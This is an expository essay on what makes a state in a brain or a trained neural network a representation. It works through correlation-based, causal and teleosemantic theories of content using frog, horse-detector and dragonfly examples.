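# What makes a learned system's internal state a representation of the world

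## What has to be explained when a state is said to represent something?

A representation, as philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists use the word, is an internal state that is about something and can be correct or incorrect about it. The belief that today is sunny is about the weather, and it is false if today is rainy. Simpler states seem to have the same property. A pattern of firing in a frog's visual system that triggers a snap of the tongue may be about a fly, and a list of numbers inside an image classifier may be about a horse. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, a term Franz Brentano revived in 1874. It is puzzling because firing neurons and lists of numbers are ordinary physical or computational items, and most such items are not about anything. Philosophers who want a naturalistic theory of content try to explain the difference using only causes, statistics,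 functions or history, without assuming any meaning. One large family of answers appeals to the history that explains why a state exists, and another appeals to the reasons that would justify it.

A theory of representation has to explain what makes a state a representation at all, and why it has one content rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls these the "representational status question" and the "content-determination question". People can agree on one and disagree about the other. Two biologists may both accept that a frog's firing pattern represents something in front of the frog, while one takes the content to be *fly* and the other *small dark moving thing*. A physiologist can also know exactly how a person's heart rate varies with excitement and still deny that the heart rate represents anything.

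### Vehicle, content and error

The item that does the representing is the vehicle, and what it is about is the content. The two have quite different properties: a vector of numbers that represents a horse has a length and a direction, but no mane. People who study neural networks often blur this distinction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers sometimes use "feature" for a part of the network, such as a unit or a direction among its activations, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Which contents a network has learned is a separate research question from which of its parts carry them.

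In machine learning, "representation" also has a looser use, in which every intermediate state of a network counts as one. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks this use is too broad to pick out anything of theoretical interest, and cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that it makes "representation" a name for whatever is causally relevant to the processing. It also makes the question of whether a state is a representation trivial, so this section is concerned with the more demanding sense.

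Representation is hard to explain because a state that represents something can be wrong about it. In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice observed that certain spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. Grice called this natural meaning, and it leaves no room for error. A belief does, since a doctor can believe that a healthy child has measles. A theory that explains only natural meaning therefore does not fully explain representation, and many philosophers hold that a state that could not misrepresent would not represent at all.

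Misrepresentation can also explain mistakes in behavior. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the mistake to the model's treating "waltzes" as a verb. Whether or not this explanation is true, it makes sense only if some state in the model represents the word's part of speech, even when it does so incorrectly. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, discuss a case from human vision that distinguishes error from lack of information. Someone who puts on prismatic glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for things on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where things are, yet its states carry exactly as much information about the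 scene as before, because flipping an image removes none.

Misrepresentation must also be error by a standard that holds without an outside interpreter. The sign "%" means percent, and a red octagon means stop, only because people have settled on those uses, so their meaning is derived. Theories of mental content try to explain meaning that is not derived. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) calls this intrinsic meaning and traces the worry about machines to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined a learner with no language and nothing to study but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The learner could go from symbol to symbol without ever reaching anything the symbols are about. In a later thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable, picks up the statistical patterns in two castaways' messages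 and starts to answer in their place. The castaways find the replies meaningful, but the question, for language models too, is whether the replies or the states behind them would mean anything with nobody there to read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière need a standard of error that is independent of interpreters to argue, against the intuition that the octopus example encourages, that some states of language models do have intrinsic meaning.

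### What goes on in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The weights are the network's parameters, and they start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds in an example, compares the output with a target, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody specifies what a given unit should respond to. In image classifiers, early layers tend to become sensitive to edges, and later ones to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene.

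A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, then estimates a probability for every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next in that context and lowers the probability of the others. This stage, called pre-training, uses a large part of the text on the internet. In post-training, developers adjust the model further using instructions, people's preferences among its answers, or success at tasks.

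The numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input form an activation, usually treated as a vector. Activations are the obvious candidates for vehicles of representation, but how to divide them up is less obvious. Researchers began with single units, then turned to directions across many units and to automatic methods that break an activation into a small number of active features. Those methods do not yield a unique set of features, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes, so which items are the vehicles remains underdetermined.

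A probe is a small model that learns to read a property from another model's activations. The researcher collects activations for many inputs, pairs each with the true label (noun or verb, horse or no horse), trains the probe on some of the pairs and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about the property, but this is a weaker result than it sounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's word vectors contain just as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. This follows from the theorem that processing cannot add information. By the same reasoning, the raw pixels of a photograph already hold whatever a deeper layer could hold about the horse in it. The layers change how easily a later stage can extract that information.

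Researchers also intervene on a network's activations. They delete part of an activation (ablation), swap in an activation from another input (patching) or push it along some direction (steering), then observe the effects downstream. Harding proposes a test of this kind for whether a network uses the information that a probe has found about a property. The test is to degrade the activation's information about that property, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether performance on the task drops. Leaving everything else unchanged is hard because one activation carries information about many properties at once.

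### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose a researcher finds a unit that looks like a horse detector and tests it on 1,000 images.

| Images | Number | Unit fires |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 100 | 95 |
| Cows at night | 40 | 30 |
| Everything else | 860 | 0 |

The researcher wants to say that the unit represents horses, but misses a few and mistakes cows for horses in the dark. On that reading, 95 of its 125 firings are correct, or 76%. If the unit instead represents *horse or cow at night*, all 125 are correct. Choosing the content that best fits the firings will eliminate error in general, because anything that makes the unit fire can be added to what it is said to represent.

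A more refined measure of correlation does not help. The usual one is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average surprise in X and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. In this example, the unit's firing shares 0.33 bits with the presence of a horse and 0.47 bits with the presence of a horse or a cow at night. The highest value, 0.54 bits, is for the absurd content *one of the 125 images that made it fire*.

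Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem in the 1980s. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply it to the claim that large networks converge on a single representation of reality as they grow. The evidence for convergence comes from comparing which inputs different networks treat as similar. But two horse detectors that both fire for the same cows at night would agree perfectly by that measure, and their agreement would not show whether both represent "horse or cow at night" or both mistake cows for horses.

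Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, distinguish this problem from a related one, the distality problem, which concerns the chain of causes between an object and the state. A horse causes a pattern of light, which causes a pattern of pixels, which causes the unit to fire. We have to explain why the content should be the horse rather than the pixels, which are present every time the unit fires.

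Roche and Sober also give a reason not to choose a content by fit alone, though it applies only in some cases. Given 15 data points, a curve with 15 adjustable parameters passes through all of them but will probably predict the sixteenth badly. The Akaike Information Criterion, a standard tool for choosing among models, therefore subtracts a penalty for each parameter from the score for fit. In Roche and Sober's illustration, the perfect curve scores −15 and a straight line that fits less well scores −3.4, where higher is better. The penalty is a good reason to reject *one of these 125 images*, but it doesn't favor *horse* over *horse or cow at night*. In their scheme, a hypothesis of the form "flies or pellets" has no more adjustable parameters than "flies", so the choice between two such hypotheses depends on fit, and *horse or cow at night* fits the counts above much better. Roche and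 Sober say explicitly that the verdict depends on the data, and that they are asking what counts as evidence for a content, not what makes it the content.

Their paper does remove one reason for preferring error-free contents, the thought that evolution would weed out states that are often false. They compare two imaginary frogs. One has a single state for *fly or pellet*, so it is never wrong and eats both. The other has separate states for flies and airgun pellets but often confuses them. Suppose pellets are five times as common as flies, eating a fly brings 2 units of benefit, and swallowing a pellet does 80 units of harm. The second frog then does better even if it confuses the two nine times out of ten, because the harm it avoids by refusing one pellet in ten far exceeds the benefit it loses by missing flies. Real frogs need not be like this. The example shows only that frequent error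 is compatible with biological success, so theorists are not generally entitled to redefine contents until the errors disappear.

Another problem with correlation is that it runs both ways, whatever content we assign to the state. The firing of the unit reduces uncertainty about horses by 0.33 bits, and the presence of a horse reduces uncertainty about the unit by the same amount, because mutual information is symmetric by definition. Representation isn't symmetric. A map of Toronto is about Toronto, but Toronto is not about the map, even though someone who knew the streets could predict most of the lines on it. Baker and colleagues note that if carrying information were all there is to representing, causes would represent their effects just as effects represent their causes. Resemblance fails for a similar reason, as Dennis Stampe argued in 1977. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like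 her identical twin Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it.

### Two attempts to repair the causal story

Causation does have a direction, so several philosophers tried to define content in terms of causes. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) begins with a strict notion of information, on which a state carries the information that a horse is present only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of a horse is one. The counts for the unit above put that probability at 0.76, so the unit does not carry the information that there is a horse, only that there is either a horse or a cow at night. Because a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, this notion leaves no room for error, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also notes.

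Dretske tried to explain how a state can misrepresent by appealing to a learning period. While a creature is learning, a teacher makes sure that only horses, in good light, trigger the state. The link formed in that period fixes the state's content, so if a cow triggers the state later, the state misrepresents the cow as a horse. Fodor's main objection is that a cow seen in the dark during the learning period would also have triggered the state, so the lessons fit *horse or cow at night* as well as they fit *horse*. The theory can't appeal to the teacher's intention to teach *horse*, because intentions have content themselves, and the theory was supposed to explain content without presupposing any.

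A cow in the training set would have had the label "cow", and training would then have corrected the unit. But a person would have chosen that label, so the correction again depends on the teacher's intention. Dretske later changed the theory and tied content to what a state has the *function* of indicating.

Fodor's own proposal, which uses neither lessons nor history, is that mistakes depend on correct uses. Cows at night trigger the state only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering it, cows would stop too, but better light could stop cows from triggering it without affecting horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out three conditions, which are applied here to the horse case. First, it is a law that horses cause the state. Second, anything else that causes the state does so in a way that depends on this law, while the law does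 not depend on that other connection. Third, the dependence holds at a given moment, whatever order the connections arose in. If all three hold, the state means *horse*, and cows trigger it in error. The third condition rules out a counterexample from Pavlov, in which a bell makes a dog salivate only because food once did, but salivation does not mean food.

This asymmetric dependence gives the right result, but it is hard to say why the dependence should hold. A cow in the dark throws a pattern of light on the eye, and the pattern sets off some neurons. It is unclear why that would stop happening if horses no longer set them off. It would be circular to answer that people mistake the cow for a horse, because they would not make that mistake unless the state meant *horse*, and the dependence was meant to explain that meaning. Some causes do not seem to depend on horses at all. A microelectrode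 can set off the neurons directly, much as a researcher can set a network's unit to its firing value.

Suppose that cows at night trigger the image classifier's unit because their outlines produce some of the same pixel patterns as horses. The links from horses and from cows to the unit then both run through those patterns, and both seem to depend on the link from the patterns to the unit. This brings back the distality problem, because the unit's content now seems to be *horse-like outline* rather than *horse*. Fodor's critics have raised the same problem about retinal images. No method of picking out the causes that fix content has won general agreement, and the recurring complaint is that each one presupposes some meaning.

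### True, in working order, justified

"The detector got it wrong" can mean that the detector's state is false or that the mechanism behind the state is malfunctioning. Said of a thinker, "got it wrong" can also mean that the state is unjustified because the available reasons did not support it. Arguments about representation become confused when people do not separate these meanings.

Whether a state is true, whether it is justified, and whether the mechanism that produced it is working properly are separate questions. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its state is plausibly false, but nothing in the frog is broken, because frogs' eyes have always worked like that. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the right reading whenever the room happens to be at 20. A farmer who knows that only horses graze in the far field, and who sees a large shape there at dusk, is justified in believing that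 it is a horse. If the shape is a neighbour's cow that got through the fence, the belief is false, even though the farmer's eyesight and judgement are sound. A gambler's hunch can be true without any reason behind it. And if overconfidence helped people's ancestors survive, a mechanism that produces false and unjustified cheerful beliefs may be doing what natural selection kept it for.

The standards also differ in kind. A damaged pineal gland that no longer secretes melatonin is malfunctioning, because secreting melatonin is its function, but nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. Philosophers who appeal to functions generally insist that such norms are descriptive. Justification is harder to describe that way, because to call a belief unjustified is to say that the believer had better reason to think something else, which appears to be a claim about how one ought to think.

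Truth is the standard that a theory of representation most needs to explain, but the theory cannot start from it. Whether the 30 firings for cows at night are false depends on whether the unit's content is *horse* or *horse or cow at night*, which is what is in dispute. So each family of theories starts from one of the other two standards and tries to explain truth from there. Teleosemantics starts from working order. It holds that content depends on the function of a state, or of the mechanism that makes or uses it, and that this function usually comes from the past effects that explain why the mechanism was kept. Normative accounts start from justification and hold that a state has its content because of what would count as a reason for or against it. In the case of the 30 cows, a teleosemanticist would ask what firing did in the past that led training to preserve the unit, while a normative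 theorist would ask whether discovering that the animal is a cow would give the system a reason to withdraw its verdict.

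## How can a history of selection give a state its content?

Hearts regularly pump blood and make a thumping noise. A doctor can learn a lot from the noise, but hearts are for pumping. The usual explanation is historical. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and had offspring with similar hearts, so past pumping, unlike past thumping, helps explain why hearts exist today. Philosophers call pumping the heart's selected-effects function, meaning the past effect that explains why selection kept the trait. Most teleosemanticists explain content in terms of such functions.

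*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a rough definition on which an item can have a function F in two ways. It can be a copy of earlier items that did F, and exist partly because they did F. Or it can derive the function from the device that made it, if that device has the function F and normally performs it by making things of this kind. Derived functions matter because many states of mind are new. A chameleon's skin can take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because that is what the pattern-making mechanism is for.

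The selection can be recent, and it need not be genetic. Penguins' flippers descend from wings, but flight stopped helping penguins long ago, so some theorists count only recent selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that others also count learning by reward, cultural copying, and the process by which a brain keeps some of its connections and loses others.

A history of selection supplies a standard that an item can fail to meet. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function. Millikan contrasts this with Robert Cummins's account, on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. On that account, clouds arguably have the function of making rain, because the water cycle depends on it, even though clouds have no purpose. A heart that cannot pump no longer has the function of pumping, because Cummins's account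 requires a part to be able to perform its function.

The same standard gives a first account of error. If a state in a frog's brain has the function of occurring when there is a fly to catch, it can still occur when there is no fly. It then fails to perform its function, however an observer interprets it. This can happen even when every part of the frog works properly, because performing a function also requires suitable surroundings. A healthy heart, for example, can't pump blood in a body that has lost its blood. Something can also have a function it rarely performs. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, though that is their function.

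The account so far explains how a state could be wrong if its function involved flies, but not why the function involves flies rather than food or dark specks. The main versions of teleosemantics differ on that question.

### Conditions for the consumer's success

Ruth Millikan's theory, first published in 1984, starts with a producer that makes a state and a consumer that responds to it. Selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. They can be separate animals, as when a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive for cover. To find out what the splash means, we look at the past occasions on which responding to splashes helped beavers survive, and ask what match between splash and world explains why it helped. Diving saved beavers when danger was near and wasted energy when it was not. A splash therefore means that there is danger at the place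 and time of the splash.

Signals usually belong to a family, and a single rule determines the content of each one. Honeybees returning to the hive perform a waggle dance whose length and direction vary with the distance and direction of nectar. The bees that follow the dance find nectar because each possible dance corresponds to a possible location. The same rule gives content to a dance that no bee has performed before.

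In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue is the consumer. The consumer's function is to get food into the frog. It succeeded in the past because there was food where the tongue went, so Millikan takes the state to mean *frog food here, now*, which makes the state false when an inedible pellet sets it off.

Appealing to a history of selection deals with two of the problems that defeated correlation. The frog's state may correlate better with *food or pellet* than with *food*, but only the food ever nourished frogs. A pattern of light on the retina also came before every successful snap, but the light did not nourish them either. The state does not have to be reliable, as long as it matched food often enough for frogs to benefit.

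Past success also depended on many other conditions. Every frog that caught a fly needed oxygen, but the state surely doesn't mean *food here, and enough oxygen*. Defenders of the theory reply that the content includes only conditions specific to the state, and oxygen is around whether or not the state occurs. Infection is harder to exclude, because some flies are infected, and a frog that eats one may get no benefit from it. Karen Neander objected that the content then becomes *uninfected food, with no crow standing by*, and so on without end. Millikan replied that the frog's eyes cannot have had the function of matching states to such a specific condition, because the light that reaches them carries no information about infection. This reply may not be enough, because if most small dark moving things in the pond are healthy flies, the sight of one is evidence of uninfected food just as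 it is evidence of food.

Papineau gives a similar theory as a schema. Suppose a consumer responds to a state R with behavior B, and the consumer's function is to bring about a result E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B leads to E. For example, vervet monkeys look up when they hear the alarm call for eagles. Imagine that 95 out of 100 such calls are responses to clouds and airplanes. The call still means *eagle*, because looking up saves a monkey's life only in the five cases where there is an eagle. *Eagle or cloud* fits more of the calls, but it does not ensure that looking up saves the monkey.

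For creatures with beliefs and desires, Papineau explains the content of desires first. A desire's content is the result that selection or learning favored it for producing. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desire it works with. If a desire for food and some belief together send a person to the fridge, the belief's content is that there is food in the fridge, because that condition would make the trip satisfy the desire. The theory does not have to tie every belief to survival, since a desire for water is satisfied once water gets into the body, even if the stomach then fails to absorb it.

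People never act on one belief at a time, though. The trip also depends on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether the person can walk. Papineau therefore applies the formula to whole sets of beliefs, then isolates one belief's contribution by comparing the different sets that include it. New desires are also a problem, because someone could want to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree even though nobody has a history of being rewarded for doing so. Papineau could say that such desires recombine concepts that got their content in simpler ones, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this solution unconvincing until somebody works out the details.

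Beliefs can also be useful because they are false. Suppose that most people overrate their own social standing, and that this keeps them from withdrawing from company. This seems to be a problem for a theory that explains a belief's truth by its success. Papineau replies that the belief has two functions, to keep up morale and to guide action toward whatever the person wants, and that only the second fixes content. The false belief fails at this second function. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest for a $100 prize because they overrate their popularity will not get the money. The reply is reasonable, but it means that functions alone do not settle content. A theory must also specify which of a state's functions counts, and Papineau builds that choice into his account of what a belief is.

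Frogs probably have no desires in this sense. Separate visual channels control how they catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from threats, and an injury can destroy one ability and leave the others intact. Papineau therefore applies the schema to the prey-catching system alone, using the idea of a specific function, the most immediate effect that a component is supposed to have. The heart's specific function is to pump, and it still performs that function if the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen. Likewise, the prey-catching system has performed its function once it has caught an insect, even if the frog cannot swallow or digest it. Papineau concludes that the frog's state means *flying insect in that direction*.

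Consumer-based theories of content can give strange results. In a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski, color-blind creatures called kimu live in a valley where predators, the snorf, hunt at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things trigger, along with a liking for red. These kimu climb the hills each morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, their state means *no snorf this way*, because the absence of snorf explains the state's success. But a kimu will walk up to a red flag even in the middle of a crowd of snorf, and Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red.

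Millikan accepts the result. Papineau argues that the intuition relies on details missing from the story. If seeing red guided many behaviors in the kimu, such as finding apples and avoiding blood, then the condition that made all of them succeed could well be the presence of something red. But if the state only moves the animal away from predators, *predator-free* is not such an odd thing for it to mean. This seems right, though limited, and it makes content depend on how many uses a state has.

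### Theories that start from causes

Fred Dretske and Karen Neander explained a state's content by what the state responds to, and used functions to pick out which of its causes it represents. On Dretske's later theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function.

Dretske soon found a difficulty in this proposal. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down toward low-oxygen mud, which they need because oxygen harms them. A bar magnet held nearby will steer them up into water with more oxygen, where they die. This is misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate local magnetic north. The history of selection is consistent with both descriptions, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field.

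Dretske responded in 1986 by requiring learning. If an animal can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, no fixed list of nearby signs can explain its internal state. *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives learning a different role. Suppose, for example, that a rat gets food for pressing a lever only when a lamp is on. Some state in its brain already indicates that the lamp is on, but at first the state has no effect on the rat's movements. Reward then makes the state a cause of pressing because of what the state indicates, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating that the lamp is on. If a reflection triggers the state when the lamp is off, the state misrepresents the lamp as on. Content also helps explain behavior on this account, since the rat presses when it does because of what the state indicated during learning.

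If a frog's prey detector is innate, the 1986 theory leaves its content undetermined, and the 1988 theory implies that it lacks the kind of content that explains behavior. This is a serious problem for both theories, because innate perception seems to be one of the clearest cases of representation.

Neander's theory does not require learning. A sensory system can have the function of responding to something, which means entering a certain state because that thing caused it to. A state in such a system represents C when selection favored the system for producing the state in response to C. Light reflected from C would also pass this test, so Neander adds a second condition. If selection favored responding both to C and to some nearer cause, then responding to the nearer cause must have been a means of responding to C, and not the other way round. The frog's eye responds to objects by responding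 to light, so its state represents the object rather than the light.

The frog's state represents *something small, dark and moving*, because selection favored a response to things that look that way. Selection cannot have favored a sensitivity to nutritional value, because no frog's visual system had one. So a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake. Misrepresentation is still possible, because a frog with damage to its thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand or at its own limbs, which are not small, dark specks.

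Neander's main argument is that this is the content scientists need. Researchers who study frog vision explain how the brain picks out prey by size, shape and motion, and a state that meant *food* would not help explain that. Papineau objects that Neander's verdict rests on the assumption that a trait in a healthy animal cannot fail just because the surroundings are unhelpful. The bloodless heart suggests that this assumption is false, but Neander's appeal to the science does not depend on it. They disagree partly because they aim to explain different things. Content about looks helps to explain how frogs detect prey, while content about food helps to explain why detecting it benefits them.

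The theory covers only perception. As Millikan noted, tomorrow has never caused a thought about tomorrow, so causes cannot account for the content of all thoughts.

### Task functions and structural correspondence

A more recent theory, presented in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018), draws on both approaches. It concerns the simpler representations that psychologists and neuroscientists find in the brain, rather than beliefs, desires and conscious states. The theory begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilized. An outcome is robust if the system reaches it from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers in response to changes in both temperature and light just barely meets this requirement, while one that responds only to temperature does not. An outcome can be stabilized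 by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by its contribution to the individual organism's survival.

If the system produces the outcome because its internal states stand in some useful relation to the world, that relation fixes what the states represent. The relation can be correlational information. A state correlates with many things, and the function determines that the relevant correlation is the one that explains how the system achieves its outcome. Shea does not require a separate producer and consumer, which is an advantage when the theory is applied to brains, where the same area often does both jobs.

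The other relation is structural correspondence. Suppose each internal state in a set is paired with an item in the world. The set corresponds structurally to the world if a relation among the states mirrors a relation among the items, so that whenever two states stand in the first relation, their paired items stand in the second. On a street map, for example, distance on paper mirrors distance on the ground.

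Shea's main biological example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region with cells that fire when the rat is in particular places. Cells for neighboring places tend to activate one another, so closeness in activation corresponds to closeness in space. A rat can run through a sequence of these cells before it sets off, which helps it choose a short route. The relations among the cells can explain why this planning works, but a cell's correlation with the rat's present location cannot, because during planning the cell fires while the rat is somewhere else.

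Correspondences are easy to find. If ten neurons are ordered by size, their order will match the order of ten towns along some road. This match gives the neurons no content, because nothing in the brain depends on it. Shea therefore counts a correspondence towards content only if the system exploits it to perform its task functions.

The theory probably agrees with Millikan's about the frog. Selection stabilized catching food, which frogs do from many positions and in varied conditions, and the correlation between the state and food explains how snapping caught food. The theory may therefore face the same problem about infected flies.

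| Theory | What fixes the content | What the frog's state means | Is the state false when a pellet triggers it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The condition that explains the consumer's past success | Frog food here | Yes |
| Papineau | The condition that ensures that the prey-catching system does its specific job | Flying insect here | Yes |
| Dretske | What learning recruited the state to indicate | Nothing determinate, if the detector is innate | No settled answer |
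| Neander | The cause that the visual system has the function of responding to | Something small, dark and moving here | No |
| Shea | The information or structure that explains how the system performs its task | Probably food here | Probably yes |

### Can history settle on one content?

In 1990 Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that functions leave content indeterminate. Suppose that in the frog's pond flies, and only flies, are small dark moving things. Selection for catching flies was then equally selection for catching small dark moving things. Whether we call the mechanism a fly detector or a dark-speck detector seems to be up to us, in which case its content isn't a fact about the frog.

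Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* divides this objection into two problems. The horizontal problem is the distality problem, which here is whether the state represents the insect or the pattern of light it casts on the eye. The vertical problem is which of the insect's properties the state represents, such as being a mosquito, being small, being nutritious or being free of poison. Artiga's main example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that fire only when a small target moves in the right direction through the right part of the visual field. Their activity sends the dragonfly after the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time.

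Looking to the consumer solves the horizontal problem, because the light did not feed the dragonfly. The vertical problem remains, because the mosquito's size, food value and lack of poison all helped to explain why catching it benefited the dragonfly. Including all of these properties would make the content determinate, but nobody who studies dragonflies thinks that their neurons represent *small, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito*.

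Artiga keeps Millikan's theory and adds a step for choosing among the properties that an explanation of the consumer's past success has to mention. The content is the property that best explains why the others tend to occur together. To make this more precise, Artiga considers ordered pairs of properties in which the first helps to explain the second. For the dragonfly these include (mosquito, small), (mosquito, winged) and (mosquito, nutritious). Mosquitoes develop wings and stay small through known biological mechanisms, whereas being small does not make anything nutritious or winged. Being a mosquito therefore comes first in nearly all of the pairs, so on this account the neurons represent mosquitoes.

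The same method gives sensible results in other cases. Honeybees collect water and spread it through the hive, where it evaporates and cools the nest. The bees succeeded because what they collected was liquid, evaporated and cooled the nest, but it had these properties because it was water. The method therefore gives the content *water*, which matches biologists' description of the bees as foraging for water. For toads, which also snap at small dark moving things, the content is *fly*. This explains why they snap at bits of cardboard, which they mistake for flies.

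Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. None of these explains the presence of the others, and Artiga accepts that the content is then *mosquito or aphid or leafhopper* and so on, which *bug* approximates fairly well. This disjunction is fairly harmless, because every item on the list fed dragonflies in the past and pellets did not. A more serious doubt is whether *mosquito* belongs on the list of properties at all. Artiga follows Millikan in using the least detailed explanation of past success, and the least detailed explanation of why a dragonfly got fed might mention only something nutritious that it could catch. Another question is why relations among an insect's properties should settle what a dragonfly's neurons are about. Artiga answers that attributing content is already a way of explaining compactly, and that using the most explanatory property makes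 the explanation more compact. That is a reason to prefer the attribution, but it does not show that the attribution is true.

A critic could still propose that the state's content is *mosquito or flying pig*, since that property was also present whenever a mosquito was. Artiga, following Kim Sterelny, points out that gerrymandered properties like this cause problems for every kind of theory, including theories of scientific laws, so it is unfair to expect a theory of content to solve the problem on its own.

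Some indeterminacy may be tolerable. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan grants that what selection favored is often vague, but holds that the vagueness is local and leaves most contents fixed within fairly narrow limits. The frog example partly supports this. Whether the frog's state means *food*, *fly* or *flying insect*, it is false when a pellet triggers it, so we can be more confident that the state is wrong than we can be about exactly what it represents. But if the state means *small, dark and moving*, as Neander holds, it is true. That disagreement is between two theories, and a more precise account of the frog's history would not resolve it.

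### Where the first contents come from

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics cannot explain how anything came to represent in the first place. Wu accepts that natural selection works without meanings. But for teleosemanticists, a state that varies with the surroundings counts as a representation only if something downstream uses it in the right way, and Wu argues that an organism that uses a state to guide what it does is already treating the state as a representation. If so, teleosemantics can explain which content a state has in a system that already uses contents, but not how such a system arose. Explaining that by an earlier system of the same sort leads to a regress. Wu compares this to explaining the first replicator by appeal to genetic replication.

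The best answer is that "use" can be purely causal. Papineau argues that a consumer can interpret a state just by acting in a way that suits some condition, without having a further thought about the state. If interpretation did require such a thought, we would have to explain that thought's content too, and there would be a regress.

In an imaginary population of tiny swimming larvae, a chemical in their cells rises in shade, as a side effect of a drop in temperature. In a few larvae, a mutation makes the same chemical stop the hairs they swim with. At this point there is only a chain of causes from shade to stillness, and nothing represents anything. But the shade often comes from a fish overhead, and fish find it harder to spot a larva that is not moving. Because larvae with the mutation so often go still when a fish is near, they leave more offspring, and after many generations most of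 the population has the mutation. The rise in the chemical now has the function of making the larva go still when a fish is near, so a rise caused by a floating leaf is a false alarm.

Every step in this story involves only chemistry, mutation and reproduction. The larvae needed a causal link for selection to work on, but that link did not need any content. Selection cannot explain the first replicator because it needs replicators to begin, but it does not need representations, so Wu's comparison fails at this point.

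Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, answer a related objection from Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who argue that adding a biological function to a correlation never yields anything that can be true or false. Mann and Pain agree that correlation is not content, and they concede that Dretske's and Neander's theories may be open to the objection. Millikan's theory instead starts with a correspondence between one signal and one state of affairs, which holds or fails in each case. The receiver's function determines which correspondence matters. Because selection shaped sender and receiver together, the sender is supposed to produce signals that correspond to the world in that way. A signal that fails to do so is false, regardless of how strong the overall correlation is.

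Wu could reply that the larvae are too simple to matter, because the paper is about a richer kind of representation. This kind requires, among other things, that the system's own organization register a failure as a failure, and a larva never finds out that it was wrong about the leaf. Teleosemanticists can reject this requirement for basic representation, since a frog never finds out that it was wrong about the pellet either, but they must then explain how some creatures came to detect and correct their own errors. Wu's argument is better at showing that they need this explanation than at showing that their theory is circular. The teleosemantic answer also makes representation very common. If the larva's chemical represents fish, then many other simple biological signals are representations too, and critics such as Tyler Burge think that a theory with this consequence no longer describes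 what psychologists mean by the word.

### Maps and optimization

The larva example depends on a process that kept some links between state and world and discarded others, according to how well they worked. That process need not involve genes. Some writers on AI therefore prefer a more general form of teleosemantics, in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately. Optimization here is any process that adjusts a thing, or chooses among variants of it, to meet some standard. Examples include natural selection and a cartographer correcting a draft. Training a neural network seems to be another, although whether it is selection in the relevant sense is disputed.

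A history of selection explains why the map of Toronto is about the city and not the other way round, which mutual information could not do. When the draft didn't match the streets, the cartographer changed the draft. A plan for a new suburb matches its streets just as closely, but it is more like an order or an intention than a report, because the builders shaped the streets to fit the plan.

The general form also separates what a message means from what it is evidence for. If someone says in a shaking voice that the train is late, a listener can learn about both the train and the speaker's nerves, but the words are about the train because the speaker chose them to fit it. This speaker and the cartographer both have minds, whose contents need explaining in turn. The process that shaped the bees' dance had no mind, so the explanation does not require an endless series of interpreters.

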